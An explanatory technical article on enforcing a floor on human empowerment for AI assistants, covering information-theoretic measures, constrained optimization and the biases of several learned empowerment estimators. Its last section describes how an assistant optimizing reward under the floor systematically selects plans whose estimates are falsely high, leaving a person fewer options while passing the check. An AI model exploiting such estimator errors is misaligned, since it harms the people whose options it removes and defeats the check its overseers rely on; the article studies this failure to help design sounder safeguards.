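# Enforcing a minimum level of human empowerment on a learned, noisy estimate

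## What an empowerment floor is and why it rests on an estimate

An empowerment floor is a limit on an artificial assistant, such as a household robot or a piece of software. While pursuing its task, the assistant must leave a particular person with at least a fixed amount of influence over what happens next, however much task reward a violation would bring. This influence is called empowerment and is measured in bits. A person who can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes has log2 k bits of empowerment, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

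In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure as an all-purpose goal for animals and robots. They argued that, other things being equal, an organism does well to stay where it has options, much as an Othello player does well to keep many moves available. Researchers later applied the measure to humans whom a machine tries to help, mostly as something to increase. A floor instead requires that the human's empowerment not fall below a set minimum.

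### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as messages that enter the world and its later observations as messages that come out. Write H(S) for the uncertainty, in bits, about which outcome S will occur, and H(S|A) for the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known. The difference, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A), is the mutual information between action and outcome. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, since someone who always presses the same button conveys nothing by pressing it. Empowerment is therefore the maximum over all ways of distributing probability across the actions:

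E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | s)

Here, s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent observes n steps later. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It is zero when the actions don't affect anything the agent can observe.

In a world without chance, each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, show that H(S) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and that it then equals log2 of their number. Noise lowers this value. If each of two buttons opens its own door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time, both doors are still reachable, but the capacity is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable buttons.

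The designer decides which outcomes count as different. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if one counts the sensation in the hand, but not if one counts only the visible page. *C-STEP* (2026), a method for the safe navigation of mobile robots, starts from the problem that empowerment is infinite in every state when positions are continuous and there is no noise. The designer therefore has to choose how finely to distinguish outcomes.

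The choice of measure also determines what a floor protects. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can prefer to give them vast influence over details that matter to none of their possible goals. A floor of 3 bits on channel capacity secures eight outcomes of the kind the designer chose to count, which could differ only in the colour of the wallpaper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids this problem with a measure built from the person's chances of reaching each possible goal. Like channel capacity, this measure equals log2 k bits when a person can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching the one they choose.

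### Whose influence, and over what they could do or what they do

Most empowerment research concerns the machine's own empowerment. The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which learned to build houses in the video game Crafter, were increasing their own control. For the floor, A must stand for the person's actions, and the assistant becomes part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit by defining human empowerment relative to the robot's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Without touching the person, a robot that locks a door removes outcomes the person could have reached. The designer must also decide which person the floor covers, because helping one person can disempower a bystander, the problem named in the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

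In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use a hiker on a mountain to illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment. At the peak, the hiker could walk down any of many trails. Potential empowerment is the influence available there, the maximum in the formula above. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular way of choosing trails produces, so it can never exceed the potential.

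The difference between potential and effective empowerment matters a lot for a floor. Someone who has sixteen options but takes the same one every day has 4 bits of potential empowerment and zero effective empowerment. A floor on effective empowerment would register a violation even though nobody had taken away any options, and the assistant could correct it by disrupting the person's habits. A floor on potential empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it counts options the person may never discover. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses effective empowerment, partly because the available data show how people actually act, not how they would act to maximize their influence. Potential empowerment is closer to what a floor should protect, but it is harder to learn.

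### The floor as a constraint

The usual model for an assistant of this sort is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The assistant looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π). A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on a second quantity, here the person's empowerment E(π) under that policy:

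maximize J(π) subject to E(π) ≥ c

where c is the floor in bits.

A floor differs from how researchers have usually used human empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) added it to the task reward as a bonus with a fixed weight, so a large enough task reward can outweigh a loss of empowerment. At 2 reward points per bit, a plan that takes a person from 4 bits down to 1 loses 6 points, so it is still worth carrying out if it earns 10 points from the task. A floor of 3 bits rules out that plan however large the reward.

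Training methods for constrained problems often bring the price back but let it move. The moving price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It starts at zero, and the assistant at first learns to maximize task reward alone. Suppose the person ends up with 2 bits against a floor of 3. The algorithm multiplies the shortfall of 1 bit by a step size, say 0.5, and raises λ from 0 to 0.5. The assistant now trains on task reward plus half a point per bit of human empowerment. If a shortfall remains at the next check the price goes up again, and it keeps rising for as long as the violation lasts. If the person has more than the floor requires, the price comes down, though never below zero. In one line, with η for the step size:

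λ ← max(0, λ + η (c − E(π)))

This process settles in one of two places. Either the task never threatens the floor and the Lagrange multiplier is zero, or the task competes with the person's options and the person ends up exactly on the floor. A floor is worth having because of the second case, where even a small overestimate of E(π) means the person's true empowerment is below the floor.

There may also be no policy that meets the floor, in which case the multiplier that penalizes violations grows without bound. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention the option of forbidding human power to fall below its starting level, but warn that the resulting problem may have no solution and instead study an assistant that softly maximizes human power. A floor c set in advance has the same problem whenever an illness or accident that the assistant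 did not cause takes the person below it.

So far E(π) is a single number for a whole course of events, and it can be calculated in more than one way. The textbook constrained Markov decision process limits an expected average over time. This is weak protection, because a person with 4 bits for three hours out of every four and none in the fourth still averages 3 bits. Discounting, which gives later steps less weight, weakens the protection further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a plan that leaves the person 4 bits for the first 138 steps and none afterwards still meets a floor of 3 bits on the discounted average. A stricter version requires E(s) ≥ c in every state the assistant brings about. This is closer to what most people would mean by a floor, but it needs a trustworthy value of E in each of those states, whereas an average would let some errors cancel.

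A designer can impose the floor during training, through λ, or at run time, with a filter between the policy and the world. Training shapes the whole policy, so the assistant can learn to take the floor into account when it plans, but the floor is only as reliable as the training. A filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would breach the floor. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a strong version for physical systems, which converts any proposed control signal into one that keeps the state inside the safe set at every step. That guarantee requires equations for the system's motion and the safe set's boundary, and nobody has such equations for a person's options. A filter that looks only one step ahead can also let the assistant reach a state where every available action breaches the floor.

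The two methods can work together. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) proves, under its assumptions about the control system, that an optimal policy for the constrained problem never triggers the filter. In an earlier study that trained the policy and filter as adversaries, the filter intervened about 70% of the time. But if both methods use the same faulty value of E, both will miss the same errors.

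### Why the assistant has to work with an estimate

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from the early 1970s, is an exact method for computing empowerment. It finds the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then computes d(a), the distance in bits between the outcomes that a produces and the outcomes of the current mixture of all sequences. Next, it multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, which shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive outcomes. It repeats both steps until the average of d(a), weighted by the probabilities, stops changing, and that average is the empowerment.

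The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, which soon makes the calculation impractical. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues used as an early test, the agent has five actions per step, so there are 5^n sequences of n steps: 3,125 for five steps, nearly 10 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. In a noisy world, the algorithm has to go through all of them on every pass, for every state in which the floor applies. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes a more basic obstacle, which is that the calculation needs the probability of each outcome given each action sequence, and nobody knows those probabilities outside toy worlds. When an assistant acts alongside a human, the probabilities also depend on the assistant's policy, so the calculation has to be redone after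 each training update.

Designers therefore substitute something they can compute. In most recent work, this is the output of a trained model, called the estimator. Du and colleagues needed a substitute even though they did not enforce a floor. In a small grid world, they counted the distinct end states of 1,000 sampled trajectories. For a lunar-landing game with human players, they used the variance of simulated end states. When they tried the variance measure in the grid world, with a simulated person trapped in a corner, the person's success rate fell from 100% to 99% because the inaccurate measure occasionally led the agent to block the goal. The loss was small, but the setting had only a few movable blocks, and the agent was not optimizing under a constraint.

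With Ê for the estimator's output, the rule that an assistant can follow is then

Ê(s) ≥ c

and the rule that anybody cares about, E(s) ≥ c, holds only to the extent that the two numbers agree.

No published experiment appears to have enforced a floor on a learned estimate of a person's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which includes a study with 18 users, trains a language model to maximize human empowerment. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes a run-time filter, but for the robot's own empowerment, and gives only expected results. The evidence on floors comes from related work on empowerment estimators, constrained reinforcement learning and optimization against learned constraints, and applying each finding to humans requires a separate argument.

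### A floor of 3 bits

Suppose that before the assistant acts, a person can bring about any of 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits of empowerment. The floor is 3 bits, or 8 outcomes, so the assistant may close off at most half of the person's options. The estimator's output is the true value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bit. An error of half a bit changes the estimated number of outcomes by a factor of about 1.4. When the person really has 8 options, an estimate one standard deviation too high corresponds to about 11 options, and an estimate one standard deviation too low corresponds to about 6.

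A plan that would leave the person 6 outcomes, or 2.58 bits, violates the floor, but it passes whenever the estimate is more than 0.42 bit too high, which happens about 20% of the time. A plan that leaves only 4 outcomes passes if the estimate is more than a full bit too high, which happens about 2% of the time. These are false passes. Estimates that are too low cause false rejections, so a harmless plan that leaves 12 outcomes fails the check about 12% of the time. All these rates apply to a plan that somebody picked without looking at its estimate. The false-pass rates will be different for an optimizer that searches through thousands of plans for the most rewarding one that passes.

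## Choosing an estimator and finding out which way it errs

In the 3-bit floor example, the estimator was as likely to be too high as too low. Real estimators are rarely so symmetric. Some can only be too low, as long as certain conditions hold. Others are too high by construction, and some have a maximum unrelated to the person. An assistant that maximizes human empowerment can tolerate most of these errors because it only has to rank plans. But a floor compares the estimate with a fixed number of bits, so the direction of the error determines whether it produces false rejections or false passes.

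### A lower bound from guessing the action

When a person's actions affect the outcome, someone who sees only the outcome can work out what the person did. Suppose there are eight buttons and each rings a different bell. Anyone who hears the bell knows which button the person pressed, so the person has 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons ring the same bell, the sound doesn't reveal which one the person pressed, and the person has zero bits of empowerment.

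A decoder is a model trained to make this guess. Given a state s and an outcome S, it assigns each action A a probability q(A | S, s). To turn these guesses into bits, start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. It equals the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S, s)

The last term depends on p(A | S, s), the true probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows. One can put the decoder's guess in its place and keep track of the error:

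H(A | S, s) = −avg[log2 q(A | S, s)] − D

The average runs over the person's actions and the outcomes that really follow them. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, again averaged over outcomes. It measures how many bits one loses by using q in place of p, so it is zero for a perfect decoder and never negative. Substituting this into the first equation gives

I(A; S | s) = H(A | s) + avg[log2 q(A | S, s)] + D

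Nobody can compute D without knowing p, but since it is never negative, leaving it out can only make the result smaller. The mutual information in turn can't exceed its own maximum, which is the empowerment:

H(A | s) + avg[log2 q(A | S, s)] ≤ I(A; S | s) ≤ E(s)

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003, and Mohamed and Rezende applied it to empowerment. Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the left gap closes when the decoder matches the true probabilities, and the right gap closes when the actor spreads their actions in the most informative way.

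If the person presses the two buttons equally often, and each opens its own door 90% of the time, H(A | s) is 1 bit. A decoder that assigns the matching button a probability of 90% is exactly right. Its average log-probability is −0.47, so the estimate is 0.53 bits, the true capacity. Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower the estimate, to 0.32 bits if the decoder assigns 99% and to 0.36 bits if it assigns 70%.

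This property is useful for enforcing a floor. If the estimate is at least c, and the true empowerment is at least as large as the estimate, then the true empowerment is at least c. A bad decoder therefore can't cause a false pass, though a useless one makes the assistant refuse everything. The guarantee depends on the direction of the inequality, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, print the wrong way round even though they call the same expression a lower bound.

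The bound is also convenient to compute. Mohamed and Rezende point out that the world's transition probabilities enter it only through an average, which can be estimated from recorded outcomes. Belikov adds that a decoder is usually easier to learn than a model that predicts outcomes. In an open grid world, for example, a move can end in any of four neighbouring cells, but only one action explains a given move.

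### What breaks the bound

The guarantee holds for the formula when its averages are exact and taken over what really happens. A working system approximates every part of the formula, and most of these approximations can raise the estimate.

The trouble begins with H(A | s). A robot that measures its own empowerment knows this term exactly, because it knows the probabilities with which it picks its own actions. Nobody has such a list for a person. If the designer trains a model of the person's habits, π̂(A | s), and calculates the entropy from that, a second divergence appears with a plus sign:

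avg[log2 q(A | S, s) − log2 π̂(A | s)] = I(A; S | s) − D + D′

D′ measures how badly π̂ fits the person, and the estimate is too high whenever D′ is larger than D. Suppose someone always presses the first of eight buttons, but π̂ describes an average user and gives each button the same probability. The entropy of π̂ is 3 bits. The decoder has seen only the first button, so it always predicts correctly and nothing is subtracted. The estimate stays at 3 bits, even though the other seven buttons may not be connected.

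The designer can eliminate D′ by choosing the distribution of actions instead of learning it. For example, a uniform distribution over eight buttons has an entropy of exactly 3 bits. Choosing the distribution this way also brings the estimate closer to potential empowerment. But the calculation then needs the outcomes of buttons that the person never presses, which no recording contains.

That is one reason to use a learned model of how the world responds. Another is that the assistant must check a plan before carrying it out, when no outcomes of that plan have been recorded. With simulated outcomes, the formula bounds the person's influence only inside the simulation. If the real buttons work 90% of the time but the learned model makes them work 99% of the time, a perfect decoder gives an estimate of 0.92 bits when the true value is 0.53. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) note the same weakness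 in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, for an estimator that drew both its actions and its outcomes from learned models, so that errors in either model biased the result.

Finite samples cause errors even when everything else is right. With ten presses of the 90% buttons, there is a 35% chance that all ten open the right door. The correct decoder then gives an estimate of 0.85 bits instead of the true 0.53. More recordings shrink this error, but the number of recordings limits how many bits anyone can certify with confidence.

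A decoder can also inflate the estimate by memorizing its training data. Suppose a camera photographs the room after each press of one of eight buttons that do nothing. No two photographs are identical, so a large network can memorize which button was pressed before each one. Scoring it on those same photographs gives an estimate of the full 3 bits, when the true value is zero. On new photographs the network does no better than chance, so the designer must score the decoder on recordings that were not used to train it.

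New recordings help only if they show the assistant's current behaviour, because the person's options change as the assistant's policy changes during training. If the recordings were made when the assistant left the workshop unlocked, they show a person who can get at the tools, so an assistant that has since learned to lock the workshop will still pass. Fresh data would correct the estimate, but only after the person had been locked out for a while. An assistant trained against a fixed decoder may also drift towards outcomes that the decoder misjudges.

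Calculating the bound for every state is slow, so Mohamed and Rezende train a second network to predict the bound by minimizing the squared difference from a target built on the decoder. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network's output only approximates the bound and can exceed it. A floor that relies on this output therefore loses the protection against overestimates that was the reason to choose the decoder. It would be safer to use the fast network to sort through plans, then calculate the bound on fresh samples for the plan the assistant is about to carry out.

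### Four estimators on the same recordings

Garg and colleagues adapted four existing estimators to learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trying any new actions. An estimator of human empowerment would mostly have to learn this way, since few people would agree to act at random for weeks to provide data. The recordings came from simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" that walks through a maze or pushes a ball. Nobody can compute exact empowerment in such a continuous world, so the researchers mapped each estimator's output and judged by eye whether it was high at junctions and near the ball, and low in dead ends. None of the four maps matched the one from their own method.

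The estimator based on DADS, a technique for discovering skills, was at its ceiling almost everywhere. A skill is one of K numbered ways of behaving, and the estimate measures how well the outcome identifies the skill, so it can't exceed log2 K bits. Garg and colleagues used 15 skills, which puts the ceiling at 3.9 bits. If the estimate is stuck there, a floor of 3 bits allows every plan, including one that leaves the person in a dead end, while a floor of 4 bits rejects every plan, including doing nothing.

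The way this estimator labels its data probably explains the result. It assigns each recording a skill number based on the outcome, and its training doesn't use the robot's actions. If the outcomes vary enough to sort into 15 distinct groups, the skill number and the outcome share 3.9 bits whether or not anyone chose the outcome. Building the estimator on the Barber-Agakov bound doesn't make it a measure of influence, because the bound is applied to the information shared by skill number and outcome.

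Contrastive estimators replace the decoder with a critic that compares candidates. In one version, the critic sees an outcome together with the action that produced it and N decoy actions, and scores how well each action fits. The estimate is

log2(N + 1) + avg[log2(share of the true action)]

where the share is the true action's exponentiated score divided by the total for all N + 1 candidates. No share exceeds 1, so the estimate can't exceed log2(N + 1) bits. Garg and colleagues trained with seven decoys, which puts the cap at 3 bits. A person with 16 reliable options and a person with 8 would both get 3 bits at most, and a 3-bit floor would demand that the critic never make the slightest mistake. A designer who wants to enforce c bits needs many more than 2^c candidates. The cap itself errs on the safe side, since it can only cause false rejections. In this case, however, the decoys and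 the simulated outcomes came from learned models, whose errors go in both directions, and the map was a failure.

A second contrastive version came closest to a sensible map, although it was noisy and captured only the coarse trends. It trains one critic to score how likely an outcome is given the state and the action, and another to score the same outcome given only the state. The difference between their scores, averaged over many recordings, estimates the mutual information. This estimate has no cap, but it isn't guaranteed to stay on one side of the true value. If the state-only critic scores an outcome too low, the difference is too large. When the estimate is checked against a floor, this noise causes false passes in some states and false rejections in others, and the map doesn't show which states have which error.

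The Donsker-Varadhan estimator scores real pairs of action and outcome against shuffled pairs, in which the outcome belongs to some other action. With T for the critic's score, it computes

average T over real pairs − log(average e^T over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data this is another lower bound. With limited data the second term depends on the few shuffled pairs that happen to match. Suppose a person has eight reliable options, and the critic assigns 20 to a matching pair and 0 to any other. On average one shuffled pair in eight matches by chance, and at that rate the formula gives the correct 3 bits. But if the designer draws only seven shuffled pairs, there is a 39% chance that none matches, which makes the second term zero and the estimate 20 nats, or 29 bits. Drawing 512 pairs solves the problem for eight options, but with 1,024 options the chance that none matches is still 61%.

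Garg and colleagues used seven pairs in training and 512 to draw the map, and describe the values as virtually unbounded. This is the worst of the four failures for a floor, because a plan that leaves the person with no empowerment can still score above it. Averaging several runs doesn't help much, since one value of 29 bits outweighs many plausible ones.

Their own estimator also uses numbered skills, but it trains a policy to carry out each one. A skill adds to the estimate only if the robot can produce its outcomes on purpose. The estimate was highest at the maze's junctions and lower in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, it dropped sharply at the entrances, where the robot could end up in several places and could not control which. Any estimator used to enforce a floor should pass a test like this one, because an assistant does not give a person more choice by making their life unpredictable.

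This method also has a ceiling. With 50 skills the estimate can't exceed 5.6 bits, so no plan could meet a floor of 6 bits. If the estimate reached the ceiling everywhere, every plan would meet a floor of 5 bits. This happens easily in a deterministic environment, because 50 paths that never cross count as fully distinct even if they run a millimetre apart. Garg and colleagues deal with this by adding a little noise to the robot's actions, which makes neighbouring paths overlap.

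The content of the recordings matters as much as the formula. One setting in the method controls how closely the trained skills must resemble recorded behaviour. In one set of recordings, the ant did little but dribble whenever it was near the ball. When the researchers raised the setting from 0.001 to 0.01 on this set, the map showed low empowerment exactly at the ball, where the ant has the most options. Recordings of a person with fixed habits would produce the same kind of underestimate, and the floor would block plans that do the person no harm. If the setting is too low, the skills include behaviour that the recordings don't cover. The usable range spans only about a factor of ten.

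Estimators can be checked against a known answer only in simpler systems. Zhao and colleagues compared five estimators on a ball in a box and on a pendulum, for which they could derive the empowerment by hand. All five correctly gave high values in the middle of the box and low values at the walls. Only Zhao and colleagues' own estimator and an earlier variational method by Karl and colleagues found the correct pattern for the pendulum. Mohamed and Rezende's estimator was among those that missed it, even though a pendulum's state consists of just an angle and a speed.

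Even the two that succeeded matched only the pattern. The outputs were on different scales, so the researchers normalized them before comparing the maps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent with 3 bits of empowerment would get an estimate of 3 bits. The researchers' own method fits a model in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, because the capacity of such a channel has an exact formula. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and the number of bits depends on how much noise and force the designer assumes.

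### Estimators for people and language agents

The experiments so far all measured a machine's influence over its own future. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates a human's effective empowerment, also by taking the difference between two contrastive critics' scores. Only one critic takes the person's current action into account, so the difference shows how much that action changes the odds of each future state.

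Each critic, however, is correct only up to an unknown constant, so the overall estimate is also off by a constant. This is harmless for the paper's purpose, since adding the same number to every plan doesn't change which plan is best. But it does change what a floor guarantees. If the constant is +1 bit, a 3-bit floor on the estimate is only a 2-bit floor on the true value, and the person may end up with four options instead of eight. A designer could measure the constant in a situation where the person's actions have no effect, so the true value is zero, and then subtract it. This works only if the constant is the same across situations, and the designer would have to repeat the measurement after every round of training.

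The paper tests its estimator by checking whether the resulting assistant helps, using only simulated humans. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant and its partner scored 91 points together, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' variance measure. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4 with the estimator and 6.0 with random actions. These results suggest that the estimate ranks situations in a useful order, but they don't show whether its value in bits is accurate.

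*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents Empower, a method for training coding assistants, and tests it with real people. The method is based on the observation that programmers have little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant should type that code and stop where a real choice comes up. Empower uses a language model to estimate what is predictable, and trains the assistant on the longest stretch of human-written code to which that model gives a probability above a threshold. The threshold in the user study was one in sixteen.

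Empower uses an upper bound on I(A; S | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S, s), because it keeps only the first term, which measures how unpredictable the person's next move is. Someone who presses eight dead buttons at random would score 3 bits, although the true value is 0. The gap is probably small in a code editor, because what a programmer types stays in the file and affects what comes after. In other settings the gap could be the entire value. Empower also measures unpredictability with a language model that doesn't know the programmer, which inflates the entropy on average, just as D′ did. Both errors are unsafe for a floor, because they can make empowerment appear to meet the minimum when it doesn't.

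In the study, 18 programmers spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an ordinary model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. 78% of the participants preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study tested the assistant's usefulness but didn't compare the estimate with the programmers' actual influence. That comparison isn't necessary for Empower, which uses the estimate only to decide where a suggestion should end.

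EELMA, which Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner introduced in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026), measures the language agent's own influence. Garg and colleagues describe it as a contrastive estimator of effective empowerment that learns from collected trajectories. According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, its estimates correlate strongly with how well agents perform on large benchmarks of web tasks. To use it for a floor, a designer would have to replace the agent's actions with the person's and validate it again with a different kind of test, because a correlation would be the same even if every estimate were 2 bits too high.

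### Adding up the options a person can reach

A different approach begins with a list of things the person might want and asks how likely they are to get each one. Heitzig and Potham define a person's power as

log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the chance that the person attains goal g if they try, discounted for delay. If the goal already holds, C is 1. Otherwise, C is its average value one step later times a factor just below 1, so a computer can work backwards from the end of a plan. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability counts. Their axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, and they recommend 2.

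The argument for ζ = 2 comes from a case in which one of k outcomes happens at random, whatever the person does. Each goal then comes true with probability 1/k, and the formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k. At ζ = 2 this is −log2 k, the negative of the score for full control. An assistant therefore can't meet a floor on this measure by adding randomness, as it could if the estimator counted random variation in outcomes as the person's control.

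Heitzig and Potham's measure and channel capacity both give log2 k for k reliable options, but they can differ when options are unreliable. Two buttons that work 90% of the time have a capacity of 0.53 bits, while Heitzig and Potham's measure gives log2(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. They prove that their measure never falls below the capacity when ζ = 1 and a perfectly rational person makes a single choice. A plan can therefore meet a 3-bit floor on one measure and miss it on the other, so the designer has to set c for the measure in use.

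C(g) depends on a model of how people pursue their goals, so it can account for human mistakes. In one common model, a person choosing from a menu of k options picks the one they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. Heitzig and Potham show that power then peaks at a certain menu size and declines as further options overwhelm the person. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits, with about 19 options, so no menu can meet a floor of 3 bits. A modest increase in the assumed β, to 3.5, makes that floor achievable, because a menu of 32 options then gives 3.1 bits.

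The most dangerous errors are nonzero probabilities for goals the person can't reach. Suppose a person can reach nothing beyond their present situation. The goal that already holds contributes 1 to the sum, so their true power is log2 1 = 0 bits. The list also contains 200 unreachable goals, and the trained model gives each of them a probability of 0.2 instead of zero. At ζ = 2 these add 200 × 0.2² = 8 to the sum, which raises the estimate to log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. A 3-bit floor would therefore allow a plan that takes away every option the person had.

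The result is worse without the exponent. At ζ = 1, just outside what the axioms allow, the measure is the logarithm of the expected number of attainable goals. The 200 false goals contribute 40 to that number, which alone would give 5.3 bits, and the full estimate is 5.36 bits.

These errors accumulate as the list of goals grows. The model can't give an unreachable goal a probability below zero, so every mistake about such a goal raises the sum, and many common classifiers never output exactly zero. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what large language models have learned about people and the world, and a language model could easily supply thousands. With 10,000 unreachable goals, a probability of 0.03 for each produces 3.3 bits.

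A larger exponent suppresses false options but also penalizes real ones. At ζ = 4, the 200 false goals add only 0.4 bits, but the estimate for a person with eight real options, each attainable 80% of the time, drops from 2.6 bits to 2.1. A cut-off may be better. If only goals with a probability of at least 0.5 count, the 200 false goals add nothing, and an unreachable goal counts only if the model overestimates its probability by at least 0.5. Real options with a probability below 0.5 no longer count either, but this error is in the safe direction because it lowers the estimate.

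The list of goals can also inflate the estimate, even if every probability on it is correct. Someone who can only walk to the shop has one option, or 0 bits, but if the list counts eight routes to the shop as separate goals, the same person has 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a set of goals invites this kind of distortion and manipulation. They describe an alternative that treats every possible state of the world as a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list, but trivial differences such as the colour of the wallpaper then count again. They also warn that convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

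Still, a list of options is the only estimate that somebody can test entry by entry, by asking the person to try to reach each goal. When the options that matter fit on a list that people can check, such as the rooms someone can enter or the accounts they can use, a count with a high cut-off is probably the best basis for a floor. When they don't, the decoder bound is the better choice, with a fixed distribution of actions and fresh recordings of the current assistant. The designer can first test either one in a situation where the person has no influence. The count should then be exactly zero and the bound no more than zero, apart from sampling error.

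## How a constrained optimizer exploits estimator error

Checking that an estimator gives zero for a person with no influence is a useful test, but it covers only a situation the designer picked. An assistant searching for high-reward plans under an empowerment floor selects its own situations, and it tends to end at plans whose empowerment estimates are too high, because those plans combine a high reward with a passing estimate. This can happen even if the estimator has no bug and the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

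### Searching through many plans

Suppose the floor is again 3 bits, the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bit, and the assistant can choose among 1,000 plans that violate the floor. Each plan truly leaves the person 2 bits, or four outcomes, and earns more task reward than any plan that respects the floor. Each has a 2.3% chance of being estimated at 3 bits or more, so about 23 pass by mistake. The chance that none passes is about one in ten billion.

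The optimizer takes the most rewarding of the 23. This is the same as going down the list from the most rewarding plan and stopping at the first one that passes, which on average is the 44th. Although the estimator rejects 97.7% of the plans that violate the floor, the assistant still chooses a violating plan, just a slightly less rewarding one, and the person ends up with four outcomes instead of eight.

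The chosen plan does not look suspicious. The tempting plans that pass have an average error of 1.19 bits, so a typical estimate is 3.19 bits, just above the floor. Inspecting passing plans at random would understate the risk. If the assistant also had 100 harmless plans that leave 4 bits, about 98 of them would pass, and false passes would make up only 19% of the passing plans. But the assistant would still choose a false pass almost every time, because the tempting plans offer more reward. A designer therefore has to measure the error rate among the plans the optimizer chooses.

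A longer search finds worse violations. A plan that leaves the human only 1 bit of empowerment needs an error of four standard deviations to pass. The chance that at least one such plan passes is 3% among 1,000 and 96% among 100,000. For plans that leave 2 bits, a false pass is more likely than not among only 31.

The calculation assumes that each plan has its own independent error. If all 1,000 plans were small variations on one idea, they might share a single error, and then there would be a 2.3% chance that they all pass, and otherwise none would. A trained model's errors fall in between, since similar plans tend to get similar errors. This leaves the optimizer fewer independent errors to exploit, but it also lets the optimizer build on an error it has found. If a small change to a plan raises the estimate without helping the person, a larger change of the same kind may raise it further.

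*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related problem in decision analysis. In its simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 1,000 options, the expected disappointment would be 3.24.

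In Smith and Winkler's example, the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. Under a floor, the optimizer instead picks the plan with the highest reward, which it may know exactly, and the noisy estimate only determines which plans are available. The effect on the person is similar, because a plan that violates the floor is available only if its error is large and positive. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their simulation results, confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Likewise, plans far below a floor seldom pass, so the worst violations require either a very long search or an estimator that occasionally makes huge errors.

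*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports that this bias can be large even when the model is accurate, well calibrated and of the right form, the data come from random assignment, and the evaluation uses separate samples. These are the usual justifications for trusting such evaluations. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions it found in *Management Science* from the past decade, all but two evaluated their policies in a way that is subject to the bias. The paper studied estimates of a policy's benefit, so applying its result to a constraint is an extrapolation. But the 1,000-plan example meets the most important condition, since its estimator is right on average for every plan.

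Scoring a decoder on new recordings therefore solves only part of the problem, because an optimizer can later search for the decoder's mistakes. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the bias in evaluation by reweighting real test outcomes, which the optimizer never saw, to represent outcomes under the chosen policy. It also notes that correcting the evaluation does not produce a better policy. When enforcing an empowerment floor, the assistant benefits from learning that its chosen plan leaves the person 2 bits, but it still has to find a plan that leaves 3.

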